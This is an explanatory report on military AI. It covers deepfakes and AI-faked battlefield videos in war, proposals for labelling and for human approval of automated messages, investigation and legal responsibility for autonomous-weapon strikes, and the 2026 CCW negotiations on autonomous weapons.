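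These videos may have harmed the Russian army more than they have harmed Ukraine. A source told the *Financial Times* that false reports travel up the chain of command, and that commanders then issue orders as if troops still held ground they have left. According to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), the army reportedly removed a regiment commander in early December for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances, though ISW had not confirmed the report. Deceiving one's own commanders does not violate IHL, but civilians who falsely believe their town has fallen may flee in the wrong direction.

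Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels also spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by the monitoring company NewsGuard, reported in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The view count does not show how many people believed the clips or how many viewers were Ukrainian. The effect of the false alerts in Iran is just as hard to measure, because the genuine notices were also causing panic.

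### Proposed standards

The ICRC works on "harmful information", a term that includes falsehoods, hate speech and even true information spread with malicious intent. It usually focuses on the harm the information may cause rather than on whether it is true. It raises the issue confidentially with the warring parties and asks technology companies to help protect aid organisations.

Turning this work into commitments by states has been difficult. The ICRC's April 2024 draft of the Red Cross conference resolution, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024), referred to "cyber and information operations" in its title and in several demands. States and the Red Cross movement removed "information operations" before the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted the final text, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024),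 in October. The final text still applies the bans on terror and on inciting violations to "ICT activities", a term broad enough to include posting a video. But the ICRC did not include information operations among the six priorities it put to the UN's Global Mechanism in July 2026. The University of Birmingham's *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* calls the earlier UN working group's report a neglected opportunity.

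In *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, published by the Oxford research institute ELAC, a group of international lawyers instead set out to clarify existing law for information operations in general. Its opening examples include false claims about COVID-19 and attempts to manipulate voters. This is useful in peacetime, when IHL does not apply, but clarifying existing law can do little about a wartime lie that the law permits.

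Labelling is more practical, but it cannot cover everything. A forged order marked "made with AI" would not fool its recipient, so a general duty to label would rule out such lawful ruses, and armies would not accept it. A duty limited to official messages for civilians would restrict armies much less.

Governments could also sign their warnings digitally, so that a phone can check who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. Residents of Tehran could then have told a genuine notice from a spoofed one, provided their phones already held the sender's key. A signature proves where a warning came from but not that it is true, and it would not have stopped the November hackers if they had controlled the system that signs the alerts. Most civilians who film a strike will not sign their footage, so viewers should not treat unsigned footage as fake.

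Rules could require platforms to remove fakes quickly, but when fakes are rare, many of the videos a detector flags can be genuine, just as many of the people targeting software flags can be civilians when fighters are rare. If 200 of 10,000 war videos are fake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 180 fakes and 196 genuine videos. Deleting every flagged video would therefore destroy more genuine evidence than disinformation. Slowing the spread of flagged videos until a person has checked them would do less damage, and the platform should keep copies for investigators.

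### The danger of censorship

Governments at war already call unwelcome reports disinformation, and a treaty against false content would give them a better excuse to suppress them. An official who wanted the Minab photograph removed could have cited the accounts that called it fake. The ICRC's broad definition would be especially dangerous as a legal test, because a government could describe a true report of a massacre as information spread with malicious intent.

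The Red Cross movement has tried to answer this worry. A draft resolution by the ICRC, IFRC and Swiss Red Cross, *Building the Movement's strategic and operational preparedness to address harmful information* (June 2026), says the movement's response "does not consist of narrative control or censorship" and must respect fundamental rights. This restrains aid organisations but not governments, which do the censoring.

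A better response is to write rules that apply only to armies, not to journalists or citizens. States could, for example, forbid any party to a conflict to impersonate civil-defence or medical services in messages to civilians. Investigators could apply that rule without deciding which account of the war is true, and it would give governments no reason to delete photographs. It would also forbid fake evacuation orders meant to move civilians out of danger, but that loss is probably worth accepting to keep real warnings credible.

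### Human approval of automated messages

If a model writes 10,000 personalised messages an hour and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the army needs 28 reviewers, who will soon be approving messages as mechanically as some officers in Gaza reportedly approved targets. It makes more sense for an officer to approve the campaign, including its claims, its audience, the apparent sender and an end date. The software should then hold back any message that

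- tells civilians to move or stay
- depicts or names a prisoner
- mentions surrender, medical services or relief work

until a person has read it. An officer can rarely recall a message once people have copied it, so this check has to come before sending.

Chatbots need tighter limits because they generate answers that no officer has approved. An army may build a chatbot to demoralise soldiers, but a civilian may ask it which road is safe, and a wrong answer could get that person killed. The chatbot should refuse such questions or pass them to a person, and the army should keep logs of its replies.

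The 2024 Red Cross resolution has no clause on human approval or labelling, and the 2026 elements cover only weapons. The closest commitment is probably the Political Declaration's promise of senior oversight for high-consequence uses. A mass evacuation message seems to qualify, though the declaration does not mention one. American doctrine has also long required designated officials to approve psychological operations, but this is an internal rule from a time when an army printed one leaflet for a whole town.

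## Investigating harm and assigning responsibility

The radar-hunting drone searches farmland, attacks an ambulance and kills the three people inside. The commander who approved the mission knew from test results that about one attack in 100 would hit something other than a radar. Nobody meant to hit the ambulance, and everyone may have followed orders, so an investigator first has to find out why it happened.

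The law requires some investigation but leaves most of the details to armies. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches by their forces and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Neither the Conventions nor the Protocol specifies how to examine a strike or whether to publish the result, and an army that does not examine its strikes closely will seldom find grounds to suspect anyone. It is better for armies to look into every credible report that a strike hit civilians or a protected object, and to open a criminal inquiry if the first findings point to a crime.

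### Preserving the evidence

Software evidence disappears quickly. If the supplier sends an update the next morning, the version that attacked the ambulance may no longer exist. Investigators should therefore copy the model, its settings, the sensor data and the operators' messages on the day of the strike, and stop any automatic deletion. The drone destroyed itself in the attack, so investigators have only the data it transmitted and what the launch crew stored. An army could program its drones to send a last image and confidence score before impact, though jamming may block the transmission.

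Some armed forces don't record whether they used AI. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and *The Independent* asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without such records, a force cannot calculate how often its software contributes to mistakes, so it has little basis for claiming that the software makes strikes safer.

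### Telling a machine error from a human one

An outsider would need at least these records of the ambulance strike:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Exact software version and settings | Whether the same program makes the same mistake again |
| Original sensor data | Whether the ambulance's markings were visible |
| The program's classifications, scores and times | What it took the ambulance for, and whether it wavered |
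| A copy of the operator's screen | Whether a person could have noticed the mistake |
| Orders, approvals and changes to limits | Who chose the area and the confidence threshold |
| Test results and earlier incidents | What the commander had reason to expect |

Investigators can then run the saved version of the model on the saved images. If it classifies the ambulance as a radar again, the fault is probably in the model or its training. If it doesn't, the sensor may have failed, the enemy may have interfered with it, or someone may have saved the wrong version.

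Even a clear machine error can have a human cause. Suppose the drone gave the ambulance a score of 91. The legal review had approved a threshold of 95, but an officer had lowered it to 90 a week earlier because too many drones were finding no targets. The software misidentified the vehicle, but the drone would not have attacked at the approved threshold. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that, for the Minab school strike, it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system made the mistake.

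One strike reveals little about an AI system's error rate, so investigators also need records of its other strikes. If testing found an error rate of 1 per cent, about three in 300 strikes should go wrong. If the army finds 12, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the test conditions probably did not match those of the war.

The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) recommends keeping records that nobody can alter afterwards, including records of when the sensors disagreed and which features led to the decision. It warns that such records can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If an enemy slowly feeds false information to a group of drones over several weeks, the drones' logs will still look orderly, so investigators must also check the inputs against an independent source.

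When a drone swarm causes harm, the evidence investigators need depends on the swarm's design. If each drone attacks only when its own threshold is met, the log of the drone that attacked may be enough. If one drone leads and the rest follow, an error in the leader spreads to all of them, and investigators need the leader's log and the orders of whoever set its parameters.

Armies have good reasons to keep much of this information secret, but they could still show the full file to outside investigators with security clearance. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the logs on the day of the strike, which would make any later alteration detectable without revealing anything about the weapon.

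### Reporting and repair

The right repair depends on the cause. If the model confuses roof equipment with radar antennas, the army should stop using it near vehicles with such equipment until engineers have corrected and retested it. If an officer changed the threshold without authority, retraining the model will not help. Other armies that bought the drone also need a warning, which is one argument for a shared database of military AI incidents. *Artificial Intelligence*, from heise online, reports hopes for such a database around the REAIM summits.

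Responsible Statecraft calls for armies to disclose, in reviews after strikes, how their algorithms worked. It also proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on those in aviation. Aviation investigators look for causes in order to prevent another crash, and leave blame to separate proceedings. That separation would be useful here, because an operator who ignored a warning is more likely to admit it to someone who is not preparing a prosecution. Criminal investigators would still need their own access to the logs.

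American investigations had serious weaknesses before the current wave of AI. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, overreliance on inadequate video, failure to account for credible new information, and units that investigated themselves. The Pentagon tried to address these problems with a 2022 plan that led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in its commands. Congress wrote the centre into law, but in 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close it along with a related policy office. The Pentagon cannot repeal the law, but it can leave the centre too understaffed to do its job. By the time of the Minab strike, Central Command's civilian-harm team was reportedly down to one person.

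Lawfare blames the Defense Department, rather than AI, for preventable targeting mistakes. That distinction is less clear if the department uses AI to propose more targets while cutting the staff who would review them.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party that violates it liable to pay compensation where the case demands it, but governments usually settle such claims with each other, if they settle them at all. The United States sometimes pays victims' families directly, but it treats these payments as voluntary expressions of sympathy, so a family can receive money without an explanation or an admission that anyone broke the law.

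### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unethical for armies to use weapons that choose their own targets. He thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. He considered three candidates. The programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and could not predict every choice it would make. The commander gave the order but did not control what the machine then did. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer.

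Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which prosecutors will struggle to prove when a machine's error caused deaths. The result might therefore be illegal even though no one can be punished for it.

Sparrow's argument is weakest when the error rate is known. The commander in the ambulance case could not predict which attack would go wrong, but knew the odds and could have chosen another weapon, a smaller area or a quieter road. The argument is stronger when a weapon behaves in a way that nobody had reason to expect from its tests.

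*Whose Decision Was It?* cites a 2022 SIPRI study by Vincent Boulanin on another difficulty, which is that so many people contribute, from coders to commanders, that none may seem responsible for the whole. The engineer who accepted 1 per cent, the lawyer who approved the drone and the officer who launched it may each have acted reasonably.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any responsibility gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology itself. This is persuasive for missing logs and unclear approvals, which an army can fix, but less so for honest mistakes, since even a perfectly organised army will make some.

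People make such mistakes without AI too. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted none, and said the attack was not a war crime because the crew did not know they were attacking a hospital. Bo (2025), replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects comparisons that set humans against autonomous weapons. Such comparisons can obscure the role of the people who chose and launched the weapon. But Kunduz shows that prosecuting only intentional attacks leaves many deaths unpunished, whether a person or a machine identified the target.

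### Who answers for the ambulance

| Route | What has to be proved | Result if the 1 per cent rate is the only evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional attack | The commander meant to attack an ambulance or knew the attack would hit one | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | The commander knowingly took a serious, unjustified risk | Probably not guilty |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish | Not guilty |
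| Operator's guilt | The operator intended the harm or, in some courts, was reckless | Not guilty |
| State responsibility | The state's forces violated IHL | Depends on the precautions |
| Supplier's liability | The company knowingly helped with a crime or is liable for a defect | Unlikely |

The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires a person to intend a consequence or to know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court would probably ask what the commander knew about this attack, for which the chance of error was only 1 per cent. A prosecutor could argue instead that the commander knew the drone would eventually hit something it should not, because the chance of at least one error in 300 attacks is about 95 per cent. But the same reasoning would criminalise every artillery commander who knows that some shells go astray.

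Recklessness fits the case better. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that reckless attacks on civilians can count as wilful, although the ICC's general rule is stricter. National courts can also use offences such as manslaughter or neglect of duty. Using a drone with an error rate of 1 per cent is not reckless in itself, since a human crew might do worse. But it would be reckless for a commander to send the drone over an evacuation route knowing that it mistook one ambulance in five for a radar.

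Command responsibility was developed for superiors whose soldiers commit crimes. Under Article 28 of the ICC's statute, a military commander can be guilty if they should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply unless a person under the commander's control committed one. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to recognise "digital subordinates". A commander who ignored reports that a drone had twice attacked ambulances would then be in much the same position as one who ignored reports of soldiers murdering people. That seems morally right, but the ICC's statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so states may have to change the law.

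The operator who launched the drone within approved limits has the best defence. But if the video link still worked and the operator saw a red cross on the roof and did not press the abort button, they become the most obvious defendant.

State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person. The drone's attack is an act of the state because the state's armed forces launched it, even if someone disobeyed orders. Whether the attack violated IHL is a harder question. If the army could feasibly have checked for ambulances and did not, it violated the duty to take precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is a violation when the army took every feasible precaution.

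States could close that gap by agreeing to pay compensation for every wrongful hit by an autonomous weapon, without proof of fault. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects already applies this rule to harm on the ground. Responsible Statecraft proposes treaty-level liability for civilian harm caused by AI. Armed forces will object that they accept no such rule for artillery. The rule would help the ambulance crew's families most, because they could claim compensation without proving why the software failed. But if the payments are small, a government may treat them as a running cost.

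Suppliers are harder to hold liable. Since 1988 American courts have protected many military contractors that follow approved designs and warn the government about dangers they know of. A company that disclosed the 1 per cent rate would therefore have a strong defence, but one that hid failed tests would not. Executives who knowingly assist crimes can be prosecuted, as suppliers of poison gas to Nazi camps were in a British military court in 1946. Scharf and Bazzy also propose extending the liability of those who help, using a concept of "digital co-perpetrators". The ICC cannot try companies, but national courts sometimes can. The French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to supporting armed groups in Syria, and the Lieber Institute suggests that the American and French cases against it may signal a major shift in corporate accountability. However, Lafarge paid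 armed groups, which is very different from selling an army software that makes mistakes.

### Courts and prosecutors

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI-assisted strike, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over one. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The court's public summary of the warrants concerns starvation and attacks on civilians, among other crimes, and does not mention targeting software.

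The Minab strike is unlikely to reach the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would expose its own conduct to investigation. American military courts could try those involved, although the findings of the UN fact-finding mission do not oblige them to.

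### What the 2026 elements say

The December 2025 draft had five paragraphs on accountability. The most practical one said that states must have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law. The chair later cut it to what he called its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom pointed out on 3 September that without the words about investigating and reporting, the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for.

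States also disagreed about which verb to use. The United States proposed "need to" because, it said, "must" was only for current legal obligations, and this was not one. The United Kingdom and South Korea agreed, Russia preferred "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must". The American position is defensible for states outside Additional Protocol I. But parties to the Protocol already have to require their commanders to report breaches, which commanders can hardly do without some way of discovering them.

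States also disagreed about where they must suppress violations. Turkey wanted to limit the duty to a state's own territory, because the term "jurisdiction" was broader and more contested. Turkey's wording could exclude a drone crew at an overseas base, although states must prosecute the gravest war crimes wherever they occur.

The list of "must" paragraphs that Turkey read out on 4 September includes paragraphs 41 and 42. These were numbered 42 and 43 the day before, and they kept responsibility with people rather than machines. Russia wanted the first of the two to use both "responsible" and "accountable" throughout. The United States asked for time because "accountable" might mean only that someone is punished. Turkey's list does not include the paragraph on internal mechanisms, so that paragraph may have lost its "must".

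Campaigners wanted more on accountability. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control, and that every chain of command must be human. In June, Human Rights Watch asked states to develop common good practice on auditing, reporting and reviews after military action, and to acknowledge that contracts and private suppliers make accountability harder. Its September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked delegates to keep the words "traceable" and "explainable", but the expert group then deleted both.

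The statement also asked for references to human rights law, but accepted that these could wait for treaty negotiations. The references could matter a great deal to investigations, because human rights courts often require states to investigate deaths independently, promptly and with some family involvement. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to Germany over a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, in a case brought by a man whose two sons were killed in the strike. The court found Germany's investigation adequate, but Germany had to explain to an international court how it had investigated.

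## Negotiating binding rules

Human Rights Watch was willing to leave human rights law to be addressed in the treaty negotiations, but those negotiations have not begun. Most of the CCW's parties tried to start them in November 2026. They got a mandate to write a text by 2028, but no agreement on whether it will be legally binding.

### How the CCW makes a rule

The convention itself says little about particular weapons. Its limits are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol has to pass through four steps:

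1. The parties give an expert group a mandate, either at their yearly meeting or at the review conference they hold about every five years.
2. The group drafts a text.
3. The parties adopt it as a protocol.
4. Each state decides whether to join. The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has consented, and binds only the states that have joined.

The first three steps need consensus, which in practice means that no party objects. A government that dislikes a proposed rule therefore has three chances to block it before deciding whether to join. It can do so without criticising the rule, by objecting to the agenda.

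Many governments accept this because a ban that the strongest armed forces have joined may protect more people than one they ignore. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in war, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The laser protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

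### From 2013 to the elements

The parties first took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch, they held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created the GGE. Their mandates have gradually become more definite:

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | An informal meeting "to discuss the questions" the technology raises |
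| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, as the ICRC noted at the time. Fourteen governments, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft "Protocol VI" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president urged world leaders to start negotiations, and Guterres set 2026 as the deadline.

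Procedure took up much of the negotiating time. The parties held their 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. The GGE met for 30 days over three years and adopted the elements in September 2026, after deleting several safeguards in the final hours.

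Austria told the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the outstanding issues, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia told the same meeting that the GGE should remain a forum for discussions and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments brought three main proposals to Geneva. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the result:

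| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal in a conference paper | Binding protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
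| Adopted mandate | Text of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observer organisations had long been allowed to speak, and diplomats had expected Russia to object to their speaking, especially the European Union. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure that week, so they could not formally review how the convention was working. They continued without the observers in informal meetings to get around the veto.

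The two-year proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Løvold describes how the wording then changed:

| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
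| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. The states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. According to Stanciuc's summary of a Politico report, a Brazilian diplomat said these states feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning.

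### What the group must write by 2028

The GGE now has to write an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. It must also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Its report will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. If the group agrees on a finished treaty text, the parties could adopt it in November 2028 without another round of talks.

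The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November. It has 20 days over two years, fewer than either the 30 it needed for the elements or the 25 that the seven states wanted in 2027 alone. A ten-day session costs an estimated $348,700, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The conference also endorsed the elements. According to 日本時事新聞, their characterisation of autonomous weapons excludes systems when people determine both the specific target and the timing of the attack. The chair had mentioned only the target when he explained this exception in September. If the newspaper's summary is accurate, a munition that sets the time of its strike on a radar that people have chosen may count as an autonomous weapon after all.

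### Progress or failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, according to Jurist. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their best argument is that the group must now write an instrument, whereas its old mandate was to write only elements of one.

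The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It had used the phrase "missed opportunities" about the previous review conference, in 2021. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the latest conference's result "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

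The change of verb probably matters less than the struggle over it suggests. Diplomats who "elaborate" a text by consensus will bargain over its sentences much as negotiators do. But the verb also gives little reason to expect a treaty, since the 2021 mandate used it too (United Nations, 2022) and no treaty followed. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because without those words Russia or the United States can argue that a non-binding summary of existing law would fulfil the mandate.

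The March 2027 session should give an early sign of which reading is right. A draft that contains prohibitions and clauses on ratification and entry into force would support Thöni's view. If the group reopens the September wording, the campaigners' view will be more plausible.

### Who wants a treaty

The published counts of support measure different things:

| Number of states | What they support |
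|---|---|
| 163 | An October 2026 resolution urging the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument |
| 130 | A binding instrument, according to statements that campaigners have collected |
| 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it, by the middle of the Review Conference |
| 66 | Negotiating on the basis of the GGE's text, counting only CCW parties |

The 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. At least 35 of them are outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding. The last three counts come from Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and the coalition's later tally. The count of 98 is the best guide to support at the conference, but being "open to" a treaty is a weaker commitment than proposing one.

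| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Total support has hardly changed since 2024, although the resolutions have become more demanding. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then against in 2025 and 2026. In October, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted against, while China abstained.

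Many states that want a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing law with automated targeting decisions in mind. The seven states behind the one-year proposal added that states should address the remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. The United States and Russia still hold that existing law is enough. Russia also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

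Other governments are in between. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules along with the United States. Of those five, only Israel voted against the October resolution, so a vote for negotiations is poor evidence that a government supports a treaty. In September, China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which does not commit it to either side.

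Japan accepts the principle of limits but has hesitated to support binding rules. In 2024 it said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, but it wanted "effective" rules rather than binding ones, and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan without restricting its neighbours. That would be a real disadvantage if the banned weapons would help Japan defend itself, but a small one if Japan would never use them anyway.

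### Five possible routes

| Route | Earliest likely text | Strength | Main military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Late 2028 | Binding, but probably diluted | Could all join |
| Treaty among willing states | 2028 | Binding and possibly strict | Would probably stay out |
| General Assembly negotiation | 2028 | Binding on states that ratify | Could take part, but the US and Russia would probably not join |
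| Political declaration | 2027 | Not binding | Depends on how little it asks |
| US-China deal | Whenever both leaders want one | Depends on the wording | Only these two |

These dates are estimates, and all except the first assume that work starts early in 2027.

A CCW protocol has the best chance of including the main military powers, because none of them can be outvoted. But it would be slow. The blinding laser protocol entered into force almost three years after its adoption, and at that pace a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

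The convention has a little-used procedure for starting negotiations sooner. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 parties, he must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots pointed this out in August and counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, one more than necessary, but some of them might not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the CCW itself, which was by consensus, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto at the end.

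States that want strict rules can write a treaty without the others. After CCW talks had produced only a weak protocol on landmines, Canada invited governments in October 1996 to negotiate a ban, and they signed it 14 months later. A similar process led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

The treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines have had mixed results. A paper for the review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) says the treaty has strengthened the norm against these weapons, but also that states are joining more slowly, one has withdrawn and the weapons are still being used. Another paper reports that states outside the treaty are using, transferring and producing more cluster munitions (Convention on Cluster Munitions). Five European states near Russia have left the landmine treaty since 2025,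 which suggests that members may abandon such bans when they feel threatened.

A ban can influence the armies of countries that have not joined it when manufacturers lose so many customers that they stop making the weapon. That would be less likely if the ban restricted only software. Suppose the Netherlands joined a treaty limiting autonomous searches to one hour and Turkey did not. The company that makes the radar-hunting drone could sell both countries the same drone with different settings.

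The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, and it can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked at a conference requiring consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, and China joined in 2020. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban that the Assembly's members negotiated in 2017. Major military powers might or might not join a treaty on autonomous weapons, and large majorities in the Assembly would not oblige any state to ratify it.

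A political declaration is faster than a treaty because no parliament has to approve it. It also suits the American preference for non-binding rules. But states already have several such declarations, and the REAIM texts have been losing signatories among the major powers. Another declaration would be useful mainly if it committed states to something specific that outsiders could check, such as publishing their rules for when drones may attack without a radio link.

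A deal between the United States and China could be the quickest to reach and would cover two of the most important developers. A modest agreement could regulate behaviour, as the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea did. The two governments might, for instance, agree to keep autonomous weapons a set distance from each other's ships. Such an agreement would do more to prevent an accidental war than to protect civilians in other countries' wars. So far the two governments have only the Shenzhen understanding, which has no published text.

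A government that wants strict rules soon probably has to start outside the CCW, though it can keep attending the GGE. A government whose main aim is to restrain Russia and the United States has no good option at present. It can try for a weak protocol that they may join, or help write a strong treaty and hope that it eventually affects their behaviour.

### Checking whether states comply

Even if every major power joined a treaty, it would be hard to tell whether they obeyed it. Inspectors can count missiles and measure warheads, but someone can change one setting on a drone so that it attacks without waiting for a person's approval. A video of the strike would look the same with or without that approval.

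Inspecting a random sample of drones would not verify that an army complies with a ban on certain software, because the army could install permitted software on every drone before the visit and restore the forbidden version afterwards. If 50 of its 1,000 drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 at random would find at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time, but only if the army had not swapped the software first. The army would also have a legitimate reason to refuse to show its code, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognises a radar could design a decoy.

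In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Armies would keep a sealed record of each engagement showing who had authorised it, and give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of the record. This would make it difficult to invent an approval afterwards. But it would not reveal a forbidden attack that an army had kept no record of, or show whether the person who approved a target had examined it first.

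Some hardware is easier to inspect. A rule requiring every drone to carry a radio receiver for recall orders would be partly verifiable, although inspectors would still have to check that the drone follows those orders. Wreckage provides evidence too. Ukrainian specialists have found AI processors in captured Russian drones, but investigators can't tell from a processor who chose a drone's last target, only what the drone might have been able to do.

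States could also file annual reports, like those the landmine treaty requires, on their legal reviews, training and rules for using autonomous weapons. A state could file a false report, but an army that trains thousands of soldiers to use a forbidden mode will find it hard to keep that secret.

Some weapons treaties work with little or no inspection. The blinding laser protocol has no inspectors, and states seem to have largely respected it, probably because the weapon offers little advantage. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge programme. Armies would be tempted to use autonomy in a war with heavy jamming, and they might be able to switch it on in minutes. A treaty could therefore shape what armies buy and practise in peacetime, but its members should not rely on it to restrain an enemy that is losing.

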